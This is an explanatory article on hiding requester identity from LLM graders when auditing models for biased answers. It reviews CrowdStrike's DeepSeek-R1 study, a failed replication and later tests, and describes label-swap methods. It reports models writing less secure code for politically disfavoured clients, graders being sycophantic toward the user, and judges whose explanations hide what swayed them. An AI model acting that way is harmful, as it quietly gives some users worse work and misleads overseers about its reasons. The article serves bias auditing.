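# Hiding the requester's identity from graders who score language-model answers

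## How a grader's knowledge of the requester can distort a quality score

To test whether a language model gives some people worse answers than others, researchers send it the same task many times and change only the requester, meaning the person or group the answer is for. A person or another model then scores the answers. If the grader can see who each answer was for, the score may reflect the grader's reaction to the requester as well as the quality of the answer, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed. To prevent this, researchers mask the answers before scoring by removing or replacing details that identify the requester, much as a drug trial keeps the assessing doctor from knowing which patients took the drug.

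### Graders and audience cues

The grader can be a person, but studies with thousands of answers often use another language model, called an LLM (large language model) grader or LLM judge. The researcher can give an ordinary chat model the request, the answer and a rubric that defines a good answer, and ask for a verdict in a fixed format. The grader may mark the answer on a scale, such as from 1 for very secure code to 5 for critically vulnerable code. It may instead answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Or it may pick the better of two answers. The researcher then summarizes the verdicts for each group of requesters as an average mark, the share of answers past a cutoff, or a win rate.

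An audience cue is anything in the material a grader reads that indicates who the requester is. Cues can appear in the request itself or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's message. For example, a system prompt might mention that the code is for a bank in Tibet. Cues can also appear in the answer, so a grader that never sees the request may still learn who made it. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models programming puzzles along with one of 18 short descriptions of the developer they were helping. The descriptions varied in nationality, gender and experience, none of which were relevant to the puzzles. Traces of the description appeared in as many as 65% of the responses, for example as culturally specific greetings, and in as many as 70% of the models' written-out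 reasoning.

### Two ways a requester can change a score

Scores may differ between requesters because the model writes better answers for some of them, and this part of the gap is called the answer effect. The grader may also score equally good answers differently because of cues about the requester's identity, which is called the grader effect. A gap in a published table can contain any mixture of the two, and separating them requires scores given with and without the cues.

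Gupta and colleagues measured only the answer effect, because their scoring did not depend on who was asking. They ran the programs against unit tests (small checks that a program returns the right output) and used automatic tools to count style problems and known security mistakes. With a developer description in the prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.54 percentage points fewer puzzles on average, and for one of the 18 descriptions the drop was 3.6%. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B improved by 3.4% to 5.7% with every description, so some of the shift may come from having any description in the prompt rather than from who it described. They found no systematic pattern in security across the descriptions.

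For the grader effect, the nearest controlled evidence concerns a slightly different cue. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight language models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. They kept the code fixed and changed only the text around it. In one condition the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team; in another, to a newly hired junior developer. They also varied how the prompt framed the task and whether it reported an earlier verdict on the code. Their measure of susceptibility is a difference in probabilities:

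Pr(grader flags the code | reassuring context) − Pr(grader flags the code | alarming context)

Any value other than zero means that the verdict depends on something besides the code. All eight models were susceptible. The average size of the effect was 18.4% for the author's reputation, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 33.2% for the framing. These cues describe who wrote the code or what the reviewer's job is, not who asked for it, so the results make it plausible that graders also react to the requester but don't demonstrate it.

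In the experiment, alarming contexts made the graders more likely to flag code of every kind without making them better at finding flaws, so correct detections and false alarms rose by nearly the same amount. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" but couldn't point to the actual flaw. Most models flagged less code under a reassuring context, but some flagged more when the reassurance concerned the author's reputation or the earlier verdict. A researcher therefore can't assume a direction for the bias and correct for it in advance.

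A grader who knows who the requester is can create a false gap in quality scores or hide a real one. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a bank and 100 for a bank in Tibet, and 20 in each batch have a serious flaw. A grader that becomes stricter when it sees the word "Tibet" might flag 20 of the first bank's programs and 28 of the Tibetan bank's, so the study would report a gap that doesn't exist. Now suppose 20 of the first bank's programs and 28 of the Tibetan bank's are flawed, but the grader is more lenient with the Tibetan bank, perhaps because it applies a lower standard to small organizations in remote places. If it flags 20 in each batch, the study would report equal treatment even though the Tibetan bank got worse code. This second error is probably harder to catch, because people tend to recheck a surprising gap but not a reassuring null result.

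### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

An experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose files anybody can download and run), shows how hard it can be to tell from outside which of these has happened. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the American security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, describes a test using 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and the researchers added a phrase about the client. Some phrases named a type of organization or setting, such as a healthcare provider or an industrial control system. Some added a political reference, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong" (a spiritual movement that China bans). The researchers tried 121 configurations and ran each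 of the 50 tasks five times in each, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the full 671-billion-parameter model directly, so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could interfere.

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words. When the prompt said the client was at an industrial control system based in Tibet, the model wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 27.2% of the time. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase from 19% to 27.2% is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The company also reports that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned the Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet more generally, but it doesn't give the rates.

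When asked for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the program, read user data by an insecure method, and produced invalid PHP. When the request didn't mention the Tibetan client, it wrote a secure version. When asked for a web application for a Uyghur community, it built sign-up pages and an admin panel but left out any check on who was logged in. Repeated runs all had severe flaws. CrowdStrike's comparison request, for a football fan club's website, also produced flaws, but much milder ones. The model refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases.

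The refusals are good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 reacts to the requester, because it is easy to tell when a model has declined. The missing login check is also persuasive, since any programmer can confirm it from the code, but CrowdStrike chose which examples to publish. The 27.2% figure is a different kind of evidence because it depends on a grader's judgment.

That grader was a language model that scored each answer's vulnerability from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check it, one human annotator scored 85 randomly chosen answers with the same framework. The grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable answers that were flagged. A perfect grader gets 1.) CrowdStrike calls the grader "reasonably reliable", which seems fair for grading code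 in general.

CrowdStrike does not report whether the grader or the human annotator saw the trigger words. If the grader's prompt included the full request, none of these scores were blinded. Seeing the request could affect a score even if the grader had no view on Tibet. "An industrial control system based in Tibet" mentions a kind of machinery as well as a place, and a grader could rate the same hard-coded password as more dangerous in a power plant than in a photo gallery.

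The check on 85 answers can't settle whether knowing the requester biased the grader. There were 121 configurations, so the annotator scored fewer than one answer for each. If the 85 were drawn evenly from all of them, there is about an even chance that none was written for the industrial control system in Tibet. An overall accuracy of 91% means about eight mistakes in 85, but it doesn't show whether they are concentrated among certain requesters. If the annotator also saw the triggers and had the same bias as the grader, the two would have agreed on the biased scores.

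Each configuration produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flagged answers and 19% is about 48, a gap of about 20. A grader that is wrong 9% of the time misjudges around 22 answers in every 250. If those errors are unrelated to the requester, they make the measured gap smaller than the real one. If the grader tends to wrongly flag code for Tibet, its errors could produce much of the gap by themselves, though nothing in the report indicates that it does. CrowdStrike's incomplete disclosure of its method is not evidence that the finding is false.

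Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it gave a vulnerability rate for only one very specific trigger. The suspicion has some force. If the 250 answers in each configuration are treated as independent, a difference as large as 8.2 points between two configurations would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike had roughly 120 configurations to compare with the baseline. Its broader claim about Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong pools many configurations, so it would be much less likely to result from chance, but CrowdStrike did not publish those rates. Uren notes that a US congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices took the finding as proof of the Chinese Communist Party's intentions.

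### The failed replication

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, researchers in the AI safety training program MATS, describe four failed attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. They first copied CrowdStrike's method as closely as the published description allowed, with 20 tasks, five runs of each, two of the prominent triggers and a control, and an LLM grader scoring from 1 to 5. They found no noticeable difference. They then replaced the scale with yes-or-no questions fitted to each task and again found none. Next they set security aside and tested whether the triggers made DeepSeek-R1 a worse programmer. It solved the problems normally, even under a system prompt about a company promoting Falun Gong ideology, and began to refuse only when they added that the company had ties to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".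 Last, they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that scores code by static analysis, which searches the code for known bad patterns. The triggers made no noticeable difference there either.

Readers of the post soon noticed that, in the attempt modeled on CrowdStrike's method, the grader had labeled about 85% of the code vulnerable even when the prompt contained no trigger. CrowdStrike's figure for the same model was 19%.

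In the discussion that followed, one commenter suggested two possible reasons: the tasks were too hard for DeepSeek, or the grader was raising false alarms. Kroiz agreed that either could be true, or that he had worded the grader's prompt badly. He had counted any mark of 3 or more as vulnerable, and neither he nor Singh had a background in security. Another suggestion was to give the grader a separate rubric for each task, stating exactly what to look for, such as whether a database query keeps the user's text separate from the command. Kroiz replied that the yes-or-no version had more or less done that, and guessed that CrowdStrike had used a single rubric for everything. A commenter then read through the baseline answers and came to think that the grader's marks were right and that DeepSeek had written insecure code.

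That may be right, but it leaves the 19% unexplained. The two teams probably meant different things by "vulnerable". CrowdStrike did not publish its tasks in full, its rubric, or its threshold for counting an answer as vulnerable, and any of these can change a baseline a lot. An unrelated study, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), used an LLM to review automation scripts from three AI platforms and found vulnerabilities in every one.

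The replication is also a weak test because its baseline was already 85%, so a trigger could raise the rate by at most 15 points. The cutoff at 3 also hides any change from a moderately bad answer to a terrible one. With only 100 answers per condition, even a true rise from 19% to 27.2% would pass the usual test of statistical significance less than a third of the time. The null result from the static analysis is more interesting, because a pattern-matching program isn't affected by the mention of Tibet, so any difference would have had to come from the code. But such a program looks for bad lines of code and may well overlook a missing login check, which was CrowdStrike's most striking example.

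Kroiz and Singh's null result has more than one possible explanation. CrowdStrike's gap may have been a grader effect, which a team with a different grader and a different prompt could easily fail to reproduce. The gap may also have been real, since a grader that fails nearly everything would hide a real gap. Kroiz and Singh themselves wrote that the null result might be an artifact of their approach.

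Which copy of the model is tested might also matter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on China-sensitive topics and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of the comparison models, while the answers of a version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. Although these were political questions rather than coding tasks, two teams that use "DeepSeek-R1" through different hosts may not be testing exactly the same model.

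### Later tests

Two follow-ups in 2026 tested models other than DeepSeek-R1. For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reused CrowdStrike's prompt template on four newer Chinese models and one American one. The firm found that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt named a US government client. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder but only about 5% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote somewhat safer code for the same client. The firm calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately.

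Booz Allen's technical appendix gives less detail about the grading than CrowdStrike's report. Booz Allen states that "multiple independent methods" scored every sample, but describes none of them beyond a passing mention of Semgrep, a static analysis tool. It also doesn't report whether any grader could see the client's name, so the follow-up leaves the original uncertainty about the grader unresolved. Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs.

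The Israeli-founded startup Hirundo took a route that avoids the problem.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a test in which Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Only the client in the system prompt changed. Hirundo then attacked the running apps, 190 per client, with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An exploit either works or fails, so the client's name could not affect the scoring. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that at least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defense contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely than a neutral client's to let any logged-in user read everyone else's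 secrets.

Gaps like these have to come from the code, so the requester's identity does seem to affect the security of at least one model's answers, but the evidence is narrow. Hirundo, which ran the experiment, also publishes a modified version of Qwen3-Coder as a fix. It ran the full experiment on only one task, the one with the clearest gap in a small trial of 11. As of November 1, 2026, anoni.net had found no replication by anyone else.

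The result also doesn't carry over neatly to DeepSeek-R1. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an early Tom's Hardware article on CrowdStrike's findings, reported that American clients got the most secure code in the tests. In Hirundo's experiment, however, the American contractor's apps were easier to break into than the Chinese contractor's. Different models may well treat the same client differently, so attacks on Qwen's apps can't replace rescoring DeepSeek-R1's own answers with the trigger words hidden.

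## Testing whether a grader reacts to the requester's identity

A researcher can use a label-swap test to check a grader for this bias without knowing whether the answers given to different requesters differ. The grader scores one fixed answer several times, and the researcher changes only what the request says about the person asking. Because the answer stays the same, any consistent change in the score must come from the grader. The test takes little work compared with the studies whose scores it checks. CrowdStrike could have run it on a few hundred of the answers it had already collected.

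### Running the test

1. Collect a fixed set of answers that range from poor to excellent.
2. Write several versions of each request: one that doesn't identify the requester, one for each audience label in the study, and one with a placebo label, meaning a detail about the requester that should matter to nobody.
3. Have the grader score every answer under every version, each in a separate call, with the same rubric and settings as the main study.
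4. Repeat some calls without changing anything, to see how much the scores move by themselves.
5. For each answer, subtract the score without a label from the score with one, and average the differences. Do the same for the placebo.

For CrowdStrike's payment-processing task, the versions might look like this:

| Version | Client named in the system prompt |
|---|---|
| No label | a financial institution |
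| Audience label | a financial institution based in Tibet |
| Another audience label | a financial institution based in Taiwan |
| Placebo label | a financial institution with a staff chess club |

The answers need to vary in quality because a label can't lower a score that is already at the bottom of the scale, and a grader's score for a mediocre answer can probably vary more than its score for a perfect one. The researcher should leave out any answer that mentions the requester, since a program that greets users in Lhasa doesn't fit the label "Taiwan".

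The chess club placebo separates a reaction to Tibet from a reaction to any extra detail. Adding "based in Tibet" makes the prompt longer and the client more specific, and that alone could make a grader stricter. If Tibet raises the vulnerability score by 0.12 points and the chess club raises it by 0.10, there is little reason to attribute the increase to Tibet in particular.

Separate calls matter because a grader that sees several versions in one conversation can compare them. The survey *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical student writing samples with different descriptions of the student. The scores changed with the student's stated race, class and schooling, but also with the order of the prompts in the conversation.

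Every answer also has to appear under every label. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage by changing only the applicant's name. In one side experiment, their schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker job applications. Under one wording of the instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names 3.43, which looked like racial bias. When they compared the names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording almost disappeared.

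Repeated calls are necessary because LLM graders can give different verdicts on the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini compare the same pairs of answers repeatedly. On some questions the verdict never changed, while on one coding question the flip rate was 46%. Setting the model's temperature (how randomly it picks words) to zero reduces this variation but doesn't reliably remove it.

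### Calculating the shift

The main result is the mean paired shift:

mean shift = average of (score with the label − score without it), taken over all the answers

Comparing two scores for the same answer cancels out differences in quality between answers. Suppose a grader scores 200 programs for vulnerability from 1 to 5, once with the client described as "based in Tibet" and once without that phrase. Scores average 0.12 points higher with the phrase, and the standard deviation of the 200 differences is 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√200, or about 0.057, and the 95% interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.057, or about 0.01 to 0.23. The grader seems to mark the Tibetan client's code as slightly more vulnerable, but the true shift could be almost nothing or almost a quarter of a point.

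The researcher can work out beforehand how many answers the test needs:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / smallest shift worth detecting)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it exists. For a shift of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the formula gives about 500 answers. With only 200, the smallest shift the test would detect 80% of the time is 0.16. If the true shift were 0.12, the test would miss it more than 40% of the time.

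Averaging repeated calls can reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose scores from identical calls have a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise then accounts for 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 of the variance in the difference between two calls, out of a total of 0.8² = 0.64. If the grader scores each version four times, the noise variance falls to 0.125, the standard deviation of the differences falls to about 0.51, and about 210 answers are enough. But that takes nearly 1,700 calls instead of 1,000, so repeats make sense mainly when answers are scarce.

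The size of grader shift that matters depends on the gap in the main study. A shift of 0.1 hardly matters if the study reports a gap of 0.8 between requesters, but it matters a great deal if the gap is 0.15. The researcher should choose a threshold for this shift before seeing the data. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish that the grader is fair; for that, the whole interval for the shift has to fall inside the threshold. For job ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran set a limit of 0.090 points in advance, based on an earlier study's result, and found that any advantage for Black names was below 0.084.

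A test with many labels also needs a correction for the number of comparisons. A researcher who tries 20 harmless labels at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

Whole-number scores can conceal a small preference. A grader might give an answer a 4 under both labels, even though its probability of writing "4" falls from 90% under one label to 60% under the other and its probability of writing "3" rises. If the grader's software exposes these probabilities, the researcher can use them to calculate an average score, sometimes called a soft rating. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an audit in which nine models reviewed machine-learning papers while the researchers varied the author details. Some biases that looked weak in the ordinary ratings reappeared in the soft ratings.

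### Counting changed verdicts

For a grader that answers yes or no, the natural measure is the flip rate, the share of answers whose verdict changes when the label changes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each grader's verdict on noisy text with its own verdict on the clean version, because graders differ in their starting tendencies. The flip rate measures stability, not accuracy, so a grader that calls every program vulnerable has a flip rate of zero.

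The researcher then subtracts the rate at which verdicts flip when the prompt stays the same. If 30 of 200 verdicts change when the researcher changes the client's location to Tibet, and 20 of 200 change when the grader reads the same prompt again, the flip rate above noise is 5 percentage points. A small flip rate is hard to interpret without this comparison. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers when somebody else endorses a wrong one. Claude followed the wrong answer in 1.3% of trials when the prompt attributed it to an AI. The experiment included neutral filler text as a control, but the paper doesn't report how often models switched to that particular wrong answer after the filler, so the 1.3% may be entirely noise.

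The direction of the changes also matters. If 25 of the 30 changed verdicts go from "safe" to "vulnerable" and 5 go the other way, the grader has become stricter. If they split 15 and 15, the label has no average effect, though it may still be changing individual verdicts. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the changed verdicts to check whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would be likely to produce. A split of 25 to 5 is statistically significant by a wide margin.

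Before trusting a null result, the researcher can also plant a bias and check whether the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08 with an interval that included zero. In that arm, it could reliably detect large biases but not small ones.

### The trouble with side-by-side tests

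A researcher learns almost nothing by showing the grader the same answer twice in one prompt, with a different requester each time, and asking which copy is better.

Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under names that signaled different races, and asked them to rank the candidates, with ties allowed. The models tied the candidates 100% of the time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties weren't specific to race. When the researchers asked the models in a separate session what such a request was for, the models described 89% of both the racial and the hobby comparisons as tests of fairness or bias.

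A tie might mean that the model has no preference, that it recognized a test, or that it gave identical text identical ranks because the instructions allowed it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because whenever the content was identical, the test was also obvious. In ordinary grading, the answers differ and there is no obvious sign of a test, so a grader that ties identical copies may still show a preference on real work.

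Scoring answers one at a time avoids most of this. When the models saw a single application and later described the request in their own words, they never called it a fairness test. When they answered a multiple-choice question instead, the figure ranged from 10% to 96% across models, but that question was unreliable because it also led models to call 74% of the placebo rankings fairness tests, even though those contained no racial contrast. The label should still look natural. "I run a small bank in Lhasa" inside a request is less conspicuous than a separate line that reads "Requester ethnicity: Tibetan".

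If a study needs a grader that compares answers, the researcher can pair answers of different quality and rotate the labels so that each label appears equally often on the better answer, on the worse one, and in each position. Vohra and Ravikiran built disguised rankings this way, and the models never ranked all the candidates equal. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as, or larger than, any demographic effect they measured.

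Reassuringly, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on the 5-point scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. But the names belonged to the applicants being judged, not to people who had asked for an answer. A name is also a weaker signal than an explicit statement such as "run by the Falun Gong".

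### Direct evidence on requesters

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2026) comes closest to a published label-swap test on requesters. The researchers studied a reward model, a grader that gives each answer a single number and that developers use to train other models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of the person mentioned, who was often the user. They kept 1,737 pairs in which this should make no difference, such as requests for cooking instructions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and had the reward model score each answer under both prompts. They analyzed only answers without demographic wording, so the answer text was identical in each comparison.

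The same answer scored 0.243 higher on average when the prompt said "white" instead of "black", and 0.236 higher when it said "male" instead of "female". The "white" version won 69.0% of the comparisons and the "male" version 73.8%.

The reward model learned only to rank answers to the same prompt, so its scores under two different prompts don't necessarily share a scale. Adding 0.24 to every answer's score under one prompt would leave those rankings unchanged, so the constant part of the shift is harmless for training. But if a researcher compares average scores between groups, the 0.24 becomes part of the reported gap.

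Apart from its overall preference for the "white" prompt, the reward model gave answers a bonus when it saw the prompt they were written for. Answers written for a white user gained 0.331 from the "white" prompt, but answers written for a black user gained only 0.153. The bonus is half the difference, about 0.09. For gender it was about 0.15. The answers contained no demographic words, so the reward model must have responded to something subtler in their content or tone. A label-swap test should include answers written for each requester, because a test that uses only answers written for nobody in particular would miss this bonus.

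Demir and colleagues tested only one reward model. For race, scores changed by an average of 0.508 in either direction, about twice the net shift, so changing one word evidently moves the scores a good deal. The study had no placebo, such as swapping "left-handed" for "right-handed", to show how much of that movement was due to race.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) varied the sex of a requester who had also written the answer being graded. The user stated "I am a female" or "I am a male", gave an answer to a multiple-choice question, and asked whether it was correct. The researchers used 100 questions from each of 18 subjects and ran the test once with right answers and once with wrong ones. Wherever the difference was statistically significant, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers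 guess that models may be more agreeable toward people who are usually the targets of stereotypes.

The consistent direction is some evidence that the result wasn't just noise. But the experiment ran each question once per condition, used no placebo, and did not correct for testing several models on both right and wrong answers. The models, such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also old by now.

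A third experiment, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, made one party to an argument look like the requester. Farzi, Dietz and Carton took Wikipedia editors' discussions that ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me", so the prompt read as though that editor had pasted in the argument and asked for a ruling. Four models judged whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made the attack, and whose behavior was more problematic.

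The models blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time with the real usernames, 58.5% when the attacker was labeled "Me", and 70.5% when somebody else was. This 12-point spread grew to 16.5 points when the researchers cut the attack out of the transcript. The spread for identifying the attacker was 6.5 points with the attack visible and 8.5 without it, while the spread for detecting an attack was only about one point.

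The effect varied widely between models. Calling the attacker "Me" lowered blame by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B with the attack visible, and by 2.1 points for GPT-4.1 mini. Finding no bias in one grader therefore doesn't show that another is unbiased.

The same data show why flipped verdicts should be compared with a noise baseline. With the attack cut out, calling the attacker "Me" overturned 17.1% of the models' correct detections, but the overall detection rate only went from 29.7% to 29.9%, so most of those flips were probably due to instability rather than an effect of the label.

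The experiment also shows that a grader's bias can raise its score on an accuracy test. Calling an innocent editor "Me" seemed to make the models better at identifying the attacker, by 13.1 points in two-person conversations where the attack was visible, but the improvement disappeared with six speakers. When there are only two speakers, a model that avoids blaming "Me" gets the right answer by elimination.

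### Evidence from other labels

Most experiments vary something else about the prompt, usually who wrote the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about requesters.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better answer in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. Each answer had a label about its author or origin. They then swapped the labels within each pair and measured the change in how often the model chose the first answer.

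Labels about a text's age and its author's status had large effects. Labeling a story "written recently (in 2025)" instead of 1950 moved choices by 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smallest effect, and 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku, the largest. Calling an author educated moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points. Ethnicity had little effect (on stories, for example, 0 points for GPT-4o and 8 points for Llama 3 70B), and gender had no consistent effect.

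These small numbers don't prove that the graders ignored ethnicity. The measure is a net change, so verdicts that flip in opposite directions cancel out. With 100 pairs, even five changed verdicts that all favored the same group would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold.

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also reports a near-null result. GPT-4o rated the persuasive language in messages and arguments, then rated the text again after the researchers replaced words like "man" and "woman" with neutral ones. The pattern of differences across 19 categories hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.991 and 0.987. This is good evidence that the gendered words didn't create the pattern, but rank correlations would be just as high if those words had made every difference larger by the same amount.

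Newer and more accurate models aren't necessarily harder to sway. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) told four graders that somebody had already classified the item they were given. Without this cue, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four, at 76.3%. When the cue was misleading, its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a milder effect in this year's models. When the prompt stated that 90% of people preferred one answer, the median LLM grader from 2026 kept 89% of its verdicts. Neither experiment varied anybody's identity, so a researcher who uses a current model to grade answers for different requesters has to test it on those requesters.

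### Subjective and factual criteria

Graders seem to react more to labels when the question calls for an impression. Farzi and colleagues' data allow a fairly clean comparison, because "Who made a personal attack?" and "Whose behavior was more problematic?" both require the model to pick a person. When the attack was visible, the effect was nearly twice as large on the second question, which is more subjective. Attack detection is less useful for comparison because its answer is yes or no, never "Me". Marioriyad and colleagues similarly found an average shift, across all their labels, of about 23 points on stories and 18 on factual explanations.

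*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a similar split within the same models. Each model saw a proposed answer attributed either to itself or to another assistant. Models rated the answer about 0.10 points more reliable on a 7-point scale when it was labeled as their own, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.16. But when asked to correct a wrong answer, they did so 100% of the time under either label.

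A likely reason is that a factual question gives the grader something to check. The grader can look at whether a program verifies who is logged in, and the client's location isn't evidence either way. To rate "overall security", the grader has to decide how much each flaw matters, and a label can influence that decision. By this reasoning, CrowdStrike's 1-to-5 vulnerability scale was more open to the label's influence than Kroiz and Singh's yes-or-no questions.

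A yes-or-no format is not enough to stop a grader from reacting to the requester's identity. Sorokovikova and colleagues' models reacted to the user's sex on multiple-choice questions with one right answer, and the code reviewers in Shahriar and colleagues' experiments changed their judgments about whether code was safe. The reaction probably depends on whether the grader can work out the answer, since a model that can't find the flaw in a program has to guess, even if the question is factual.

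### Asking the grader for its reasons

Checking a grader's explanations for mentions of the requester is easier, but it can miss a large bias or suggest one where the effect is small. Marioriyad and colleagues measured how often explanations mentioned the labels. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points depending on the stated date, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual choices, although its choices shifted by only 3 points.

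A grader's explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not mention what influenced the score. In this experiment, the output format put the choice before the reason, so the model was explaining a verdict it had already given. A grader that reasons before it scores might reveal more, or might be less biased. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning for two models, the advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009. That was an exploratory check in one domain, but it is a good reason to run the label-swap test with the same reasoning setting as the main study.

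### Looking inside the grader

Researchers can examine the calculations that produce an open-weight grader's score, instead of relying on the grader's explanations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders with seven kinds of cue and examined the internal activity of three of the graders. One cue concerned identity, but again it was the identity of the answer's author rather than the requester. For example, the prompt might describe the author as an extremist.

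Negative identity labels lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 0.94 points on a 10-point scale. The drop was 0.55 on grade-school math problems and 2.03 on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, so negative labels seem to lower scores more when the subject is social. Across all the cues, negative ones lowered scores far more than positive ones raised them, so a researcher who tests only positive or neutral labels could easily miss the problem.

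To find the source of the bias, Xu and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers it computes at each layer while reading. They compared the hidden states for the same answer with and without a cue, and used many such comparisons to estimate a direction in which the cue shifts the numbers. For three negative cues, adding this shift while the model read a prompt without the cue reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it while the model read a prompt with the cue brought the scores back close to normal. A random shift of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the direction influences the score and doesn't merely accompany the bias, although other processes in the model may also bias the score.

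The same measurements can flag individual scores that a cue has probably lowered. On three benchmarks that Xu and colleagues had kept out of training, a simple predictor reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a random affected case above a random unaffected one 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63. But the method requires access to the grader's weights, and the researchers had to find examples of biased scoring before estimating the direction. For requester labels, those examples would have to come from a label-swap test.

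## Removing audience cues from requests and answers

To mask the requester's identity, a researcher first decides what to show the grader, because cues in withheld text don't need to be edited out. The researcher then has to remove any cues from the remaining text without making the answers better or worse.

### What to show the grader

The full transcript includes the system prompt, the request, any written-out reasoning and the answer. A grader that reads all of it can check whether the answer followed every instruction, but it also sees every audience cue, so its scoring is not blind.

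For most studies it is better to show graders the answer with a neutral version of the request that states the task but not who wants it done. If the requester's identity is in the system prompt and the task is in the user's message, as in CrowdStrike's study, the researcher can simply withhold the system prompt. But the answer may respond to something the grader can no longer see. In an example from Van Koevering and Field's *It's How You Ask* (2026), a user writes "Let's compose an email together" and the model replies that it would be happy to help and suggests starting with a basic structure. That opening looks like padding to a grader who sees only "Write an email to schedule a mid-year review". A program that charges customers in yuan may likewise look odd if the request no longer mentions China.

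Showing the grader only the answer removes every cue in the request, but the grader then has to guess what the task was. The grader can still notice a hard-coded password, but can't tell that the program lacks the refund function the user asked for. If a model wrote shorter programs with fewer features for one group, it might even look safer for that group, because there would be less code that could contain flaws.

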